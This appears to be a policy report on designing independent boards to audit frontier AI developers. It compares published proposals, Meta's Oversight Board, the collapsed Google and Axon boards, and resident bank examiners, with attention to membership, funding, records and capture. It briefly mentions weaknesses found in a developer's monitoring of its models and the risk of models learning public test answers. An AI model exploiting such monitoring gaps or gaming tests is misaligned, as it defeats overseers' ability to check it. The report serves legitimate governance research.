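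Independence rules also tighten from level to level. An AAL-1 auditor makes the usual conflict-of-interest disclosures. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods, limits on income from any one client, and published terms of engagement. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. Under the White House Accord, each signatory is to hire its own auditor. If the companies also pay, the audits can't exceed AAL-2 on this scale, however good the auditors are. METR's work at Anthropic would meet the payment requirement because METR accepts no fee, but it would fall short on access as long as Anthropic decides when to share details of a model's architecture.

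The higher levels depend on auditors who stay for years, which raises the risk of capture. Brundage and colleagues try to reduce this risk with payment from outside the company, stricter financial disclosure and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. At AAL-4, several teams work with no shared dependencies, so one team's loyalty to the company would do less damage.

Audit conclusions also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model. When one of these changes materially, the certificate should lapse or drop to a lower level until someone has reviewed the change. A board that meets only every few months would need staff to track these changes.

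### Four designs for a board

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would accredit audit firms, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation after serious failures. One way to inspect an audit is to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. An oversight body could also run a public tracker showing each developer's stated policies, lead auditor and latest audit findings.

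A government commission has a similar supervisory role in the plan by Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It would license several private bodies to write safety standards, certify developers that choose to join, and audit them once a year. In return, a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer itself had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. (Ball is also an author of the paper by Brundage and colleagues, so the two plans are not entirely independent.)

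Developers might choose the most lenient private certifier, so Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But if most of the large developers used the same certifier, revocation would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, and the commission might tolerate considerable negligence before doing that. Ball accepts that the power is blunt and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct, so it would do little about milder misconduct.

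In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) focus mainly on how quickly standards become obsolete. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model, then learned to take images as input, then to produce them. AutoGPT, released in early 2023, chained together calls to a language model to carry out projects with many steps, which earlier audits of the model had not tested for. A fixed numerical limit can also become a target, since a company that finds safety expensive has a reason to stop just short of the limit. The paper therefore proposes a standing board that keeps issuing guidance, with working groups for particular uses such as medicine. The board would rely largely on principles, backed by some minimum rules. Auditors would establish the facts, and regulators and lawmakers would decide what to require.

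*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a board's membership. They ask developers to answer three questions publicly: who inside the company can stop a dangerous project and who answers for letting it go ahead; who outside the company checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A small independent body would judge the answers. To pass, an answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stopping power that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested such a power can still meet this last requirement by saying so.

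The body would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline and update them every six months. It would not examine models or certify them as safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a separate supervisory team inside each developer, with power to halt specified actions, such as a very large training run or the release of agents outside a closed test environment. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing the kind of decisions the paper describes, so they have an interest in such reviews being adopted.

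The table sets out what each plan specifies for its board.

| Design | Members | Terms and removal | Money | Staff and files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Many from outside AI and auditing | Several governments appoint and remove members | Several different sources | An oversight body sees unredacted reports from AAL-3 upwards |
| Ball | Heads of expert agencies, plus political appointees from outside government | Not set | Not set | Not set |
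| Manheim and colleagues | Practising auditors, with developers, regulators and the public involved | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Five to seven named people from five fields | Three years; only other members can remove | Pooled levy, with a 20% limit per contributor | Not set |

As described, none of these bodies would rule on whether a particular model is safe. If a developer claimed that its model gave no real help to someone making a pathogen, an audit firm or one of Ball's private certifiers would have to judge the evidence. The board would later check whether the firm had done its work properly. A board that judged the evidence itself would need more scientists than any of the four designs guarantees.

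### Choosing the members

Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint the oversight body's members, to prevent capture by any one of them. To guard against capture by developers and audit firms, they want "significant representation" from outside both industries. The number of outsiders would matter a lot in practice. On a board of nine, two outsiders could ask awkward questions and record their objections, but it would take five to outvote the other members.

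Manheim and colleagues put more weight on practical experience. They imagine a board of people who build auditing systems and carry out audits, with help from industry and regulators. They also want a voice for the public, including people whom AI systems have harmed, because technical groups often leave them out. Involving developers makes sense because companies are more likely to follow standards they helped write, and without their engineers a board may ask for tests that don't work. But Manheim and colleagues also warn that companies set voluntary standards to head off regulation, and their proposal doesn't limit how many seats companies could take on the board. Without a limit, the board could become the kind of industry group they distrust.

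Ball would give some seats to the holders of certain public offices. At the federal level, these might be the heads of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US AI Safety Institute and the White House science office. A state might use its attorney general and the leaders of its public research universities. Congress and the president, or a state's legislature and governor, would appoint the other members, ideally from universities and research. An agency head can draw on the agency's staff and maintain continuity with its past work more easily than an outside professor could. But agency heads are busy, and some are replaced when the government changes.

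The private certifiers in this plan have a harder recruitment problem, because they need people who understand frontier models and many of those people own shares in the companies. Ball suggests making staff sell such holdings, barring recent industry employees from a certifier's board, or capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. A certifier that barred recent employees from its board could still learn from them as staff, whereas a low cap on staff might leave it independent but with too few people who know what to examine.

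The five-member board that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose has one seat each for AI safety research, public health or another field used to public accountability, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No developer or fund that the board judges can have a seat. This mixture is sensible for deciding whether a company has really named someone who can stop a training run, but it includes little AI expertise. The board might have only one AI safety researcher, and it could lose all its specialist knowledge of AI when that person's term ended.

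The investor's seat may also be hard to fill. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want to put the same three questions to investors, point out that the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have trillions of dollars exposed to frontier AI. Someone who knows institutional investment well has probably worked for one of these funds and may hope to go back. A retired investor might be the best choice, as long as their pension doesn't come from a fund being judged.

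Some auditors could come from outside the AI industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and might welcome the extra income. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers who should check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. For a basic review, it suggests one of the four largest accounting firms. A more ambitious review would add an AI evaluation organisation, and the most thorough would pair the accountants with experts in the relevant risks. If the audit team includes both accountants and specialists, a board can concentrate on resolving their disagreements and may need fewer specialists of its own.

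### Removal and pay

To test whether a supervisor is independent, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". On the board they propose, only a majority of the other members (three of the remaining four on a board of five) could remove someone before the end of a three-year term, so neither a developer nor a government could remove a troublesome member. The rule helps less if the whole board becomes too friendly with the companies, because the members who would have to vote for removal would be too friendly with them as well.

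The term sheet lets members choose their own chair but doesn't say who chooses the members, which is a large gap. If the contributors picked the first board, they could choose people unlikely to cause trouble, and so would never need to remove them. Letting departing members pick their successors would make the board independent of the companies, but it might keep appointing people who thought alike. Having a different institution nominate members for each of the five fields would probably be safer than either.

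Members' pay would come from a pool funded by developers and asset owners, with no contributor supplying more than 20%. If the six signatories of the White House Accord were the only contributors and paid equal amounts, each would supply about 17%. If two withdrew, the other four would have to supply 25% each, so the board would need to find new contributors or shrink its budget. The limit prevents dependence on one company but gives less protection against pressure from several companies that dislike the same judgement.

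The board would also need two years of committed funding before publishing its first judgement. This would let it survive a few unpopular decisions, but members serve for three years. Late in their first term, their pay could depend on new contributions from organisations they had already judged several times. Committing funds for at least one full term would be an easy improvement, though the companies might refuse because a shorter commitment lets them stop funding the board sooner.

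Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a voluntary contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. They see contracts as a way to gain experience while governments write laws, and they expect that companies unwilling to cooperate will have to be compelled by law.

Ball deals with political interference mainly by limiting what the commission can do. It could issue and revoke licences and conduct investigations, but it would have no general power to make rules, and it would assess applicants only on their technical ability to certify developers. This narrow remit makes the commission less attractive to a politician with wider aims, but it doesn't protect a commissioner who wants to revoke the licence of a body that certifies a politically favoured company. Commissioners would need fixed terms or limits on dismissal for that,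 and the framework sets neither.

In the plan by Brundage and colleagues, the governments that appoint members could also remove them. If one government could do this alone, a member might have to please several governments instead of one. Requiring two or more to agree would be safer. The plan is more definite about salaries, which should exceed normal government pay so that the body can compete for talent with the industry it oversees. Experts might then see a job there as a career, which would also help the body retain institutional knowledge.

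### What members may disclose

Manheim and colleagues accept that evaluators inside a company should sign confidentiality agreements, but want the agreements to be public so that readers of an audit know what the auditor was not allowed to disclose. An auditor negotiating alone may not dare to insist on publication because the company can hire someone else. A standards board could insist on behalf of all auditors, so that none would lose business by asking.

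Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report serious failures that the company repairs during the audit. A repair removes one fault, but the public should still know that the company's own checks missed it. Under such a rule, the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring would have belonged in the public report even after OpenAI said it had fixed them. Manheim and colleagues allow an exception where publicity would defeat a safety measure. This exception is reasonable, but a company could argue that it covers most of its safety measures.

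Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written record of each important decision, whose existence would be public even if some of its contents were not. The supervisor inside the company could read the full record. The public would get a summary with the name of the person who made the decision and whether anyone had challenged it. Only the supervisor would see the challengers' names, so that junior employees could object without being punished. If the company withheld something from the summary, it would have to explain why and say for how long. Such a time limit would be a useful addition to the redaction rules at Anthropic and OpenAI.

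The independent body would show each company its judgement before publication and print the company's response unchanged beside it. Other contributors would not see the judgement early. Brundage and colleagues would also let a company correct factual errors and comment on draft findings, and would keep its objections on record. They propose arbitration when the company and the auditor can't agree on a redaction, until a standards body takes over that role. Someone other than the company would then make the final decision on redactions, a power METR lacks at Anthropic.

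### Who keeps the files

A member's successor can find out why the board accepted an old piece of evidence only if someone wrote down the reason and she is allowed to read it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues solve part of this through publication. Their body would publish each company's answers as received, its judgements with reasons, and a running register of which companies had answered. A new member could read it all in an afternoon or two. But the supporting evidence would stay with the supervisors inside the companies, and the term sheet doesn't provide for a secretariat or anyone to keep the board's papers. It also doesn't stagger terms, so if the first members all started together, they would all leave three years later.

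The lack of a secretariat would matter more if the plan reached its later stage, when supervisors could take unresolved concerns to the independent body and only that body could extend an emergency stop. The body would then receive confidential evidence, often at short notice, and would have to keep track of how it had treated similar cases. Five to seven members with no staff would struggle to do this consistently.

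A standards board can work more openly. Manheim and colleagues compare their proposal with the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, which gives guidance as new accounting questions arise, and with the letters in which the US workplace safety regulator explains how its rules apply to new cases. If an AI board published its guidance in the same way, the reasons behind it would remain available after the people who wrote it had left. The board or its working groups would still have to keep some tests secret, because a model can learn the answers to a public test during training, and the test then measures very little. The proposal doesn't specify where the secret tests would be kept.

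Ball's plan makes the problem harder because developers could choose among competing private certifiers and might switch between them. The new certifier would need to know what the old one had found, but the old one would have little reason to help a competitor. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence, the certifier might close, and its records could disappear just when investigators wanted to know what it had overlooked. In principle, the commission could easily fix both problems by making the transfer of audit records a condition of every licence and keeping copies of the most important ones, although it would then need secure storage and staff to manage it.

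Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor or an oversight body to repeat the work. This is a good rule for institutional memory, since a successor could check old conclusions. It conflicts somewhat with their advice on security, which is that auditors may have to work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, to protect trade secrets. The evidence then stays with the company, and an auditor who wants to repeat the work has to ask the company for it.

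Developers have good reason to be careful about sharing files with outside reviewers. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that occurred through third parties. The figure isn't specific to auditors, but a reviewer who stores files insecurely gives attackers another way in. Recommended precautions include dividing duties among reviewers, supervising reading rooms, and logging every file a reviewer opens.

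That log could also help the board if its secretariat held a copy, with a short note on why each document mattered. A new auditor would then know what to request from the company, which would have to promise to keep the documents for a fixed number of years. The annotated log would still be sensitive, but much less so than an archive of several developers' secrets.

The EU panel has an advantage in preserving institutional memory, because the AI Office will outlast the experts' terms and can presumably keep the records of their work. A new expert could ask the Office's staff what happened to an earlier warning. However, the experts would rely for much of that memory on the Commission, which also appointed them and decides whether to renew their terms. If the AI Office had ignored an alert that later proved correct, the fullest record of its reasons would probably be in its own files.

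## Boards that technology companies set up themselves: Meta's Oversight Board and two that collapsed

Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The board has fixed terms, a permanent staff and a trust to hold its money. No proposal for an AI board sets out all three. The Oversight Board's members have spent more than five years judging a large technology company from outside, though they don't examine AI models. Google also set up an outside board, which lasted about a week, and Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, set up one that lasted about three years.

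### Part-time members and a full-time staff

Under its charter, the Oversight Board (2023) can have between 11 and 40 members, who may each serve up to three three-year terms. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other founding members with them. In 2023 the Oversight Board announced that Meta was withdrawing from the selection of members. A committee of members now looks for candidates, the whole board votes on them, and the trustees who manage the board's money formally appoint them. Meta and the public can still suggest candidates.

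The board had expected to grow to 40 members, but after three years it decided that 26 was the best number for making regular and timely decisions. Meta.mk's *„Meтa“ повикана да го засили надзорот врз лажните видеа* mentioned 21 members in its account of a March 2026 ruling, so the board may have shrunk since then.

The charter calls for staggered appointments, but 17 founding members began their second terms on the same day, 1 April 2023. Any who stay for a third term will reach the nine-year limit together in 2029, and the board could then lose much of its experience at once. Co-chairs may lead the board for only six years but can then stay on as ordinary members, which slightly reduces that risk. Two of the first co-chairs, Helle Thorning-Schmidt and Michael McConnell, are staying on, according to Carozza and San Martín in *Oversight Board Leadership Update*.

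The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) require the trustees to approve any member who wants another term and has fulfilled their contract. Trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision about content. So a member has little reason to please anyone, unlike an expert on the EU's scientific panel who hopes for a second term. But a member who turns up and does mediocre work can probably stay for nine years.

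Members work part-time, and a full-time office called the administration prepares their cases. Its director, Daniel Eriksson, used to run the anti-corruption group Transparency International, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. The director answers primarily to the lead co-chair for carrying out members' decisions about cases, and also to the board's managers for running the office. Answering to the co-chair makes it harder for the staff to start running the board themselves.

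The nine-year limit doesn't apply to case managers, so they can remember a case after everyone who decided it has left. The board also publishes its decisions in a database, so a new member can learn most of its reasoning by reading them. Members have to treat an earlier decision as highly persuasive when the facts are similar.

### From an appeal to Meta's reply

In September 2026 the board ruled on an AI-made video that imitated a Scottish politician's face and voice and added a remark about refugees that the politician had never made. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that Meta had left the video up because none of its trusted partners had flagged it and the company didn't think it directly interfered with an election. Meta hadn't labelled the video as AI-made because the uploader hadn't disclosed that it was.

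The bylaws and charter set out how a standard case like this reaches a decision:

1. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals has 15 days to appeal to the board. Meta can also refer a case itself.
2. Staff select a pool of cases, using criteria and procedures that members have set. They sort the cases by type of violation and summarise them.
3. A committee of at least three members chooses cases from the pool by majority vote. The full board can overrule it.
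4. Staff assign the case to five members, at random where possible. At least one must come from the region that the post mainly affects, and the board doesn't publish their names.
5. Staff put together a file with the user's statement, Meta's history of the case, Meta's reasons and any outside research that the panel wants. An early outline from the Oversight Board also gave the public two weeks to comment.
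6. The panel meets in private. All five must vote, and they write a decision that includes any dissent. The other members then read the draft, and a majority of the board can send the case to a new panel.
7. Staff publish the decision and translate it.

Selection can take up to 90 days, and the board aims to decide within another 90. Meta then has seven days to carry out the ruling and 60 days to reply publicly to any recommendations.

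In the Scottish case, the board found that Meta should have removed the video under its hate speech rules and should have labelled it. Meta said it would take the video down. The board also recommended that Meta use signs of AI manipulation to decide which user reports to handle first. Meta had to reply by around mid-November but was free to reject the recommendation.

Members make every ruling themselves, but staff have a lot of influence over which cases they rule on. A committee member who sees 20 summaries can't choose a case that a case manager left out of the pool, and may overlook one with a dull summary. As a safeguard, members write the selection criteria. This works for the kinds of cases members already know they want, but less well for new problems that nobody has thought to include. An easy check would be to let members occasionally draw a random sample from the rejected cases.

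### Money held in a trust

Meta pays for the board through a trust in Delaware. Thomas, Duda and Maurer (2019), in *Independence With a Purpose*, described it as a purpose trust, whose trustees have to use the money for a stated purpose instead of for named people. The trust owns a limited liability company, which signs contracts with the members and employs the staff, so none of them works for Meta. The trustees, who manage this company with the co-chairs, approve the budget but may not interfere in cases.

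Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) announced an initial $130 million for the board, and the company later promised another $150 million. The Oversight Board explained when it announced the second contribution that the company can't take the money back and the trustees can spend it only on the board. The first payment was meant to last six years, or two full terms for a member, while Rosenbacke and colleagues would require two years of funding.

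The separation is limited because Meta appoints the trustees, and they need its consent to change the trust agreement (Facebook, 2020). The trust's chair, Stephen Neal, is also a director of Nvidia. That hardly matters in a dispute about a Facebook post, but it would be a serious conflict of interest on a board that judged frontier developers, since Nvidia signed the White House Accord.

The trust also can't make Meta pay again. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs, in which the board would lose some of the people who remember its past cases.

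A month later the board announced more money to keep it running through 2028. CNA's headline, *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, gave the amount, but Tolomia (2026) wrote in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the board had not disclosed it. If CNA is right, the new money is less than half of the $30 million a year that Meta promised as a minimum in 2024. Neither account gives the board's current annual budget. By late May the board had received only half of the smaller part of the 2028 funds, because it was still negotiating its future with Meta.

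The trust protects members from losing this year's pay over an unpopular ruling, but they may still worry about the next contribution. A large enough endowment would solve this because the companies could never threaten to stop paying, though they might refuse to fund one for that reason. At a return of 4% a year, $750 million would produce $30 million annually without further payments. Several developers could share the cost, much as some plans would pool auditors' pay.

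### What the board has achieved, and its critics

The board has issued more than 200 binding rulings in roughly five years, as Tolomia reported, or about 40 a year. Its 26 members sit in panels of five, so each would serve on about eight panels a year, which seems manageable for people with other jobs. Each ruling can affect more than one post, because Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and act on them where feasible.

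Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations by December 2025 and calls the board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". Meta can respond by rejecting a recommendation, so the number of responses doesn't measure how much the company changed. A more useful count would separate the recommendations Meta carried out from those it rejected, and would come from someone who had checked what Meta did.

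Critics have questioned the board's independence since it began. Fortune (2021) pointed out that the board ultimately depended on Facebook for its money, even though another company stood between them. The board replies that its members are not Meta employees, that Meta can't remove them, and that its funding is irrevocable. This answers the worry that Meta will punish an individual member well, but is less convincing on whether Meta will let the whole board decline.

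The board also depends on Meta for information. Meta must provide what is "reasonably required" for a decision, but it can refuse a request if it decides that the panel doesn't reasonably need the information, that providing it isn't technically feasible, or that there are legal, privacy or safety concerns. Panels can ask outside experts and advocacy groups for help, which is useful for learning what a phrase means in a particular country but less so for learning how Meta's own systems handled a report.

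The board's most important limitation is probably its narrow remit. It can order Meta to remove or restore a post, but it can only advise on the policies behind the decision. It has no authority over WhatsApp or private messages, and its listed powers don't cover how Meta ranks posts. When Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration in January 2025, the board sharply criticised the changes in April but couldn't reverse them. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza maintains that the board still has a wider effect, and wrote in the 2026 funding announcement, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, that it would help Meta with the "systemic issues" behind difficult content decisions.

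Some board members also want to advise AI companies. In July 2026 the board published concerns that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). Formal work with other companies would require changes to the board's legal documents. Meta had to agree to any change in the charter and had not moved this forward by May. An AI developer that founded a board in the same way could stop it from ever reviewing a competitor. If the founders want a board that several developers can use, they should write this into its charter at the start.

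### Why Google's and Axon's boards collapsed

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's *How to design an AI ethics board* sets out five questions that help explain why the Oversight Board has outlasted the other two: what a board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has. This table includes some of the details the paper gives about all three boards.

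| | Meta's Oversight Board | Google's advisory council | Axon's ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 in early 2023 | 8 | 11 |
| Meetings | Part-time work on cases, plus one full meeting a year | Four a year planned | Two a year, with contact in between |
| Power | Binding on individual posts, otherwise advisory | Advisory | Advisory |
| Pay | Reportedly a six-figure salary | Not given | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting |
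| Staff | Its own administration | Not given | Support from an outside group, the Policing Project |

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council failed because of who sat on it. Google announced the council in 2019 with two controversial members, and employees petitioned to have them removed. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before the rest of its design could be tested.

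Schuett and colleagues recommend that a special committee with enough time and expertise choose the board's first members. Meta used a similar process, choosing a few co-chairs and then selecting the other members with them. Involving co-chairs gives people outside the company a chance to object before the members are announced, although a company that picks agreeable co-chairs may hear few objections.

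Axon's board did much better at first. It had outside support, published two annual reports and lasted three years. But in June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, including Miles Brundage, who was lead author on the auditing proposal discussed earlier.

Axon's problem concerned responsibilities and decisions more than membership. Members had no binding power, so resigning was one of their few ways to put pressure on the company. The resignations were probably an effective protest, but they also removed most of the people who knew what the board had learned. When Axon later created a new council to comment on a limited number of products, it had to start with largely different people or persuade some former members to return.

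Meta's board has the same weakness when Meta changes a policy, as it did in 2025. But its members could still make binding decisions on cases afterward, and Meta couldn't withdraw their salaries. For an AI board, the equivalent of Axon's drones would be a major model release that members first read about in the news. The founding contract could require the developer to consult the board before certain announcements and set a penalty for failing to. Schuett and colleagues point out that even a binding decision is only as strong as the contract behind it, because the board can't physically make a company obey.

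### Judging posts and judging secret evidence

The Oversight Board can usually see the content it is judging. A panel can watch the Scottish video, read Meta's published rules and decide whether the video breaks them. Anyone who has seen the video can dispute that decision. An AI audit board would have to rely on test results, internal records and perhaps details of a model's design, most of which readers of its decisions would never see. It would need members who could tell when a test was badly designed or an important result was missing.

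This makes random panels risky. Suppose three members of a 26-member AI board understand biosecurity. A panel of five chosen at random would include none of them about 51% of the time, even when the case is about whether a model helps people make a pathogen. The Oversight Board's rule about regions suggests a simple solution. Staff could reserve one or two seats on each panel for specialists in the relevant risk and fill the others at random.

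Its timetable would also be too slow for many decisions about models. A standard case can take 180 days from appeal to ruling, and a developer may well have released a new model by then. The board has a faster, 30-day procedure, but the co-chairs need Meta's consent to use it unless Meta has referred the case as urgent. An AI developer shouldn't have that veto, since it may benefit from a delay.

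Meta's right to edit decisions is a better model. Meta has about three days to review a decision that contains personal information someone hasn't agreed to publish, and may change it only to protect people's privacy. An AI board would have to permit more redactions, to cover trade secrets and instructions that could help an attacker, and allow more time to consider them. But it could still set a deadline and bar the company from changing anything else.

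An AI board would also need a way to learn of evidence that the company hasn't offered. Schuett and colleagues suggest an ethics board could act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. They expect confidentiality to be less of a problem than with other outsiders, because the board would be part of the company or have a contract with it. This could have helped the OpenAI researchers who said their dismissals would make colleagues afraid to speak. But the contract would have to name the board as a permitted recipient, or an employee who approached it could face the same accusation of mishandling secrets.

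## Resident examiners in banks and nuclear plants

An AI audit board would have to rely on people working inside the developer, as METR's six staff do at Anthropic. American bank supervisors and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, have kept their own employees inside companies for decades, and Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of the bank examiners. These agencies have had to decide how long an employee can stay at one company before starting to see things its way. One bank regulator set a limit of five years in 2014. The NRC raised its limit from seven years to ten in 2025, mainly because it was struggling to fill the jobs.

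### How resident bank examiners work

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the groups that own them, mainly through its regional Reserve Banks, so a group like JPMorgan Chase has examiners from both. Each supervisor employs its own examiners and chooses where to send them. At each of the largest banks, an examiner-in-charge leads the OCC's team and deals with the bank's senior managers.

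Bank examiners have far more power to get information than any evaluator at an AI company. Under section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code, they can look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The statute makes no exception for trade secrets, so an examiner can insist on seeing a trading model even if a manager says it is too sensitive to show. METR, by contrast, would have to ask Anthropic for details of a model's architecture and accept the answer.

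A resident team can't have every skill it needs, so it borrows specialists. A review by foreign supervisors, which the OCC (2013) published, found shortages in specialised skills and suggested that specialists work on several banks for shorter periods, which would also let them compare how different banks handled the same risk. The reviewers wanted staff close to retirement to act as mentors, and wanted examiners-in-charge and lead experts to review each other's plans and risk assessments. The most important decisions, such as those on large acquisitions, would go to a senior committee. An examiner who had become biased towards his bank would then have to defend his judgement to colleagues who didn't share that bias.

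The teams have a permanent head office behind them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) makes the OCC's Washington office responsible for policy and for directly supervising certain national banks, under a Comptroller whom the president appoints for five years. In 2025 the OCC regrouped its supervisors by the size of the banks they oversee and removed every reference to reputation risk from its handbook, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018). Examiners don't need to please the bank, but they work for an agency whose priorities can shift with the government.

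Examiners report their findings to the bank's managers and directors. The OCC calls the faults that a bank must fix "matters requiring attention". It also gives the bank a confidential rating from 1 (strongest) to 5. If the bank doesn't fix the faults, the OCC can issue a formal order, which it normally publishes. The examination report belongs to the OCC, whose rules forbid the bank to publish it without permission. An examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

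The supervisor controls what the public learns, and the bank can neither suppress a finding nor publicize a good one. But outsiders usually can't tell whether the examiners are doing a good job until a bank gets into trouble. METR publishes its conclusions about Anthropic, so METR's readers learn more than a bank's depositors do, even though METR sees less than bank examiners do.

### Rotation, shares and jobs at the bank

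The OCC faced criticism after the financial crisis, and again after JPMorgan's "London Whale" trades lost about $6 billion in 2012. According to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*, foreign reviewers recommended moving on-site examiners to a central office, particularly those who had spent more than five years at one bank. They worried that an examiner who sees only one bank may miss a problem building up across several.

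The OCC adopted part of this advice in 2014. It cut the number of resident examiners and set a five-year rotation for those who still needed to work on site, according to American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks*. The Comptroller, Thomas Curry, hoped for a "fresh and broader perspective" on each bank, according to FedFin's *OCC to Rotate On-Site Examiners at Biggest U.S. Banks*. Rotation broadens an examiner's view only if he can use what he learned at one bank when he moves to the next. METR's information barriers would prevent examiners from applying what they learned at one AI company to another.

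Treasury ethics rules bar OCC examiners, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in commercial banks, with some exceptions. Because the ban covers banks in general, examiners don't have to sell a new set of shares at each rotation. Someone still has to check that they comply. The NRC also restricts its staff's investments, and a list of cases from the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) includes violations by staff.

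In 2004, Congress added a cooling-off period for senior bank examiners (12 U.S.C. § 1820(k)). It applies to anyone who had continuing, broad responsibility for examining a particular bank for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency. For one year after leaving, they may not accept pay from that bank or its parent company as an employee, officer, director or consultant. Violators can face a large fine and an industry ban of up to five years.

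The statute leaves two fairly large gaps. A specialist who examined only the bank's trading models probably didn't have "broad" responsibility, so could join the bank the following week. A senior examiner can also go straight to one of the bank's competitors. The second gap matters more in AI, where an evaluator who had spent two years at Anthropic could move to OpenAI knowing a good deal about Anthropic's unreleased models. A one-year ban on working for any frontier developer would close it, but there are so few such employers that good candidates might decide not to become evaluators.

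The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the OCC's defences against capture in 2019. Its report, *Large Bank Supervision*, made nine recommendations, including better records of how examiners reach their decisions, checks for conflicts of interest and regular reviews of the ethics programme. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three. GAO stood by all nine.

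### Does closeness dull judgement?

The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest banking groups. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), based on interviews with staff, described examiners who deferred too much to banks, partly because they relied on bankers' goodwill for information. It also described employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors. One person told Beim's team they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks on the job.

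Beim's interviews took place just after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations, and he had no comparison group of examiners who kept their distance. But if capture can set in within three weeks, rotating examiners every five years is nearly five years too late to prevent it. Rotation between banks also does nothing about the report's other complaint, that staff feared their own bosses.

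Carmen Segarra's case led to the same complaint. The New York Fed hired her in October 2011, as part of an effort to bring in more specialists, and sent her to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in which supervisors sound very reluctant to press Goldman.

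The New York Fed said it dismissed her because of her performance and denied that it went easy on banks. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account of her work was right. The excerpts show how some supervisors talked, but journalists chose them from many hours of material, and supervisors who sound cautious in a meeting may still send the bank a tough letter afterwards. The case shows that a newcomer can't achieve much if long-serving colleagues can overrule her.

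Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, did find faults, but they didn't grasp how serious the faults were or force the bank to fix them quickly enough. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times the average for similar banks. The review attributed these failures partly to a change in the Fed's culture that made supervisors gather more evidence before acting.

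A change of team also slowed supervision. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, so the Fed moved it from its programme for regional banks to the one for large banks, and the new team took time to form its own view. Rotation usually causes this kind of delay, but here it came when the bank was changing fastest, and frontier developers change at least that fast most of the time.

A study of bank supervisors offers better evidence than these anecdotes on how much closeness matters. State-chartered banks in the US often alternate between a federal and a state supervisor at fixed intervals, so neither the bank nor the supervisor chooses who comes next. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two gave the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks failed more often where state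 supervisors were more lenient than federal ones.

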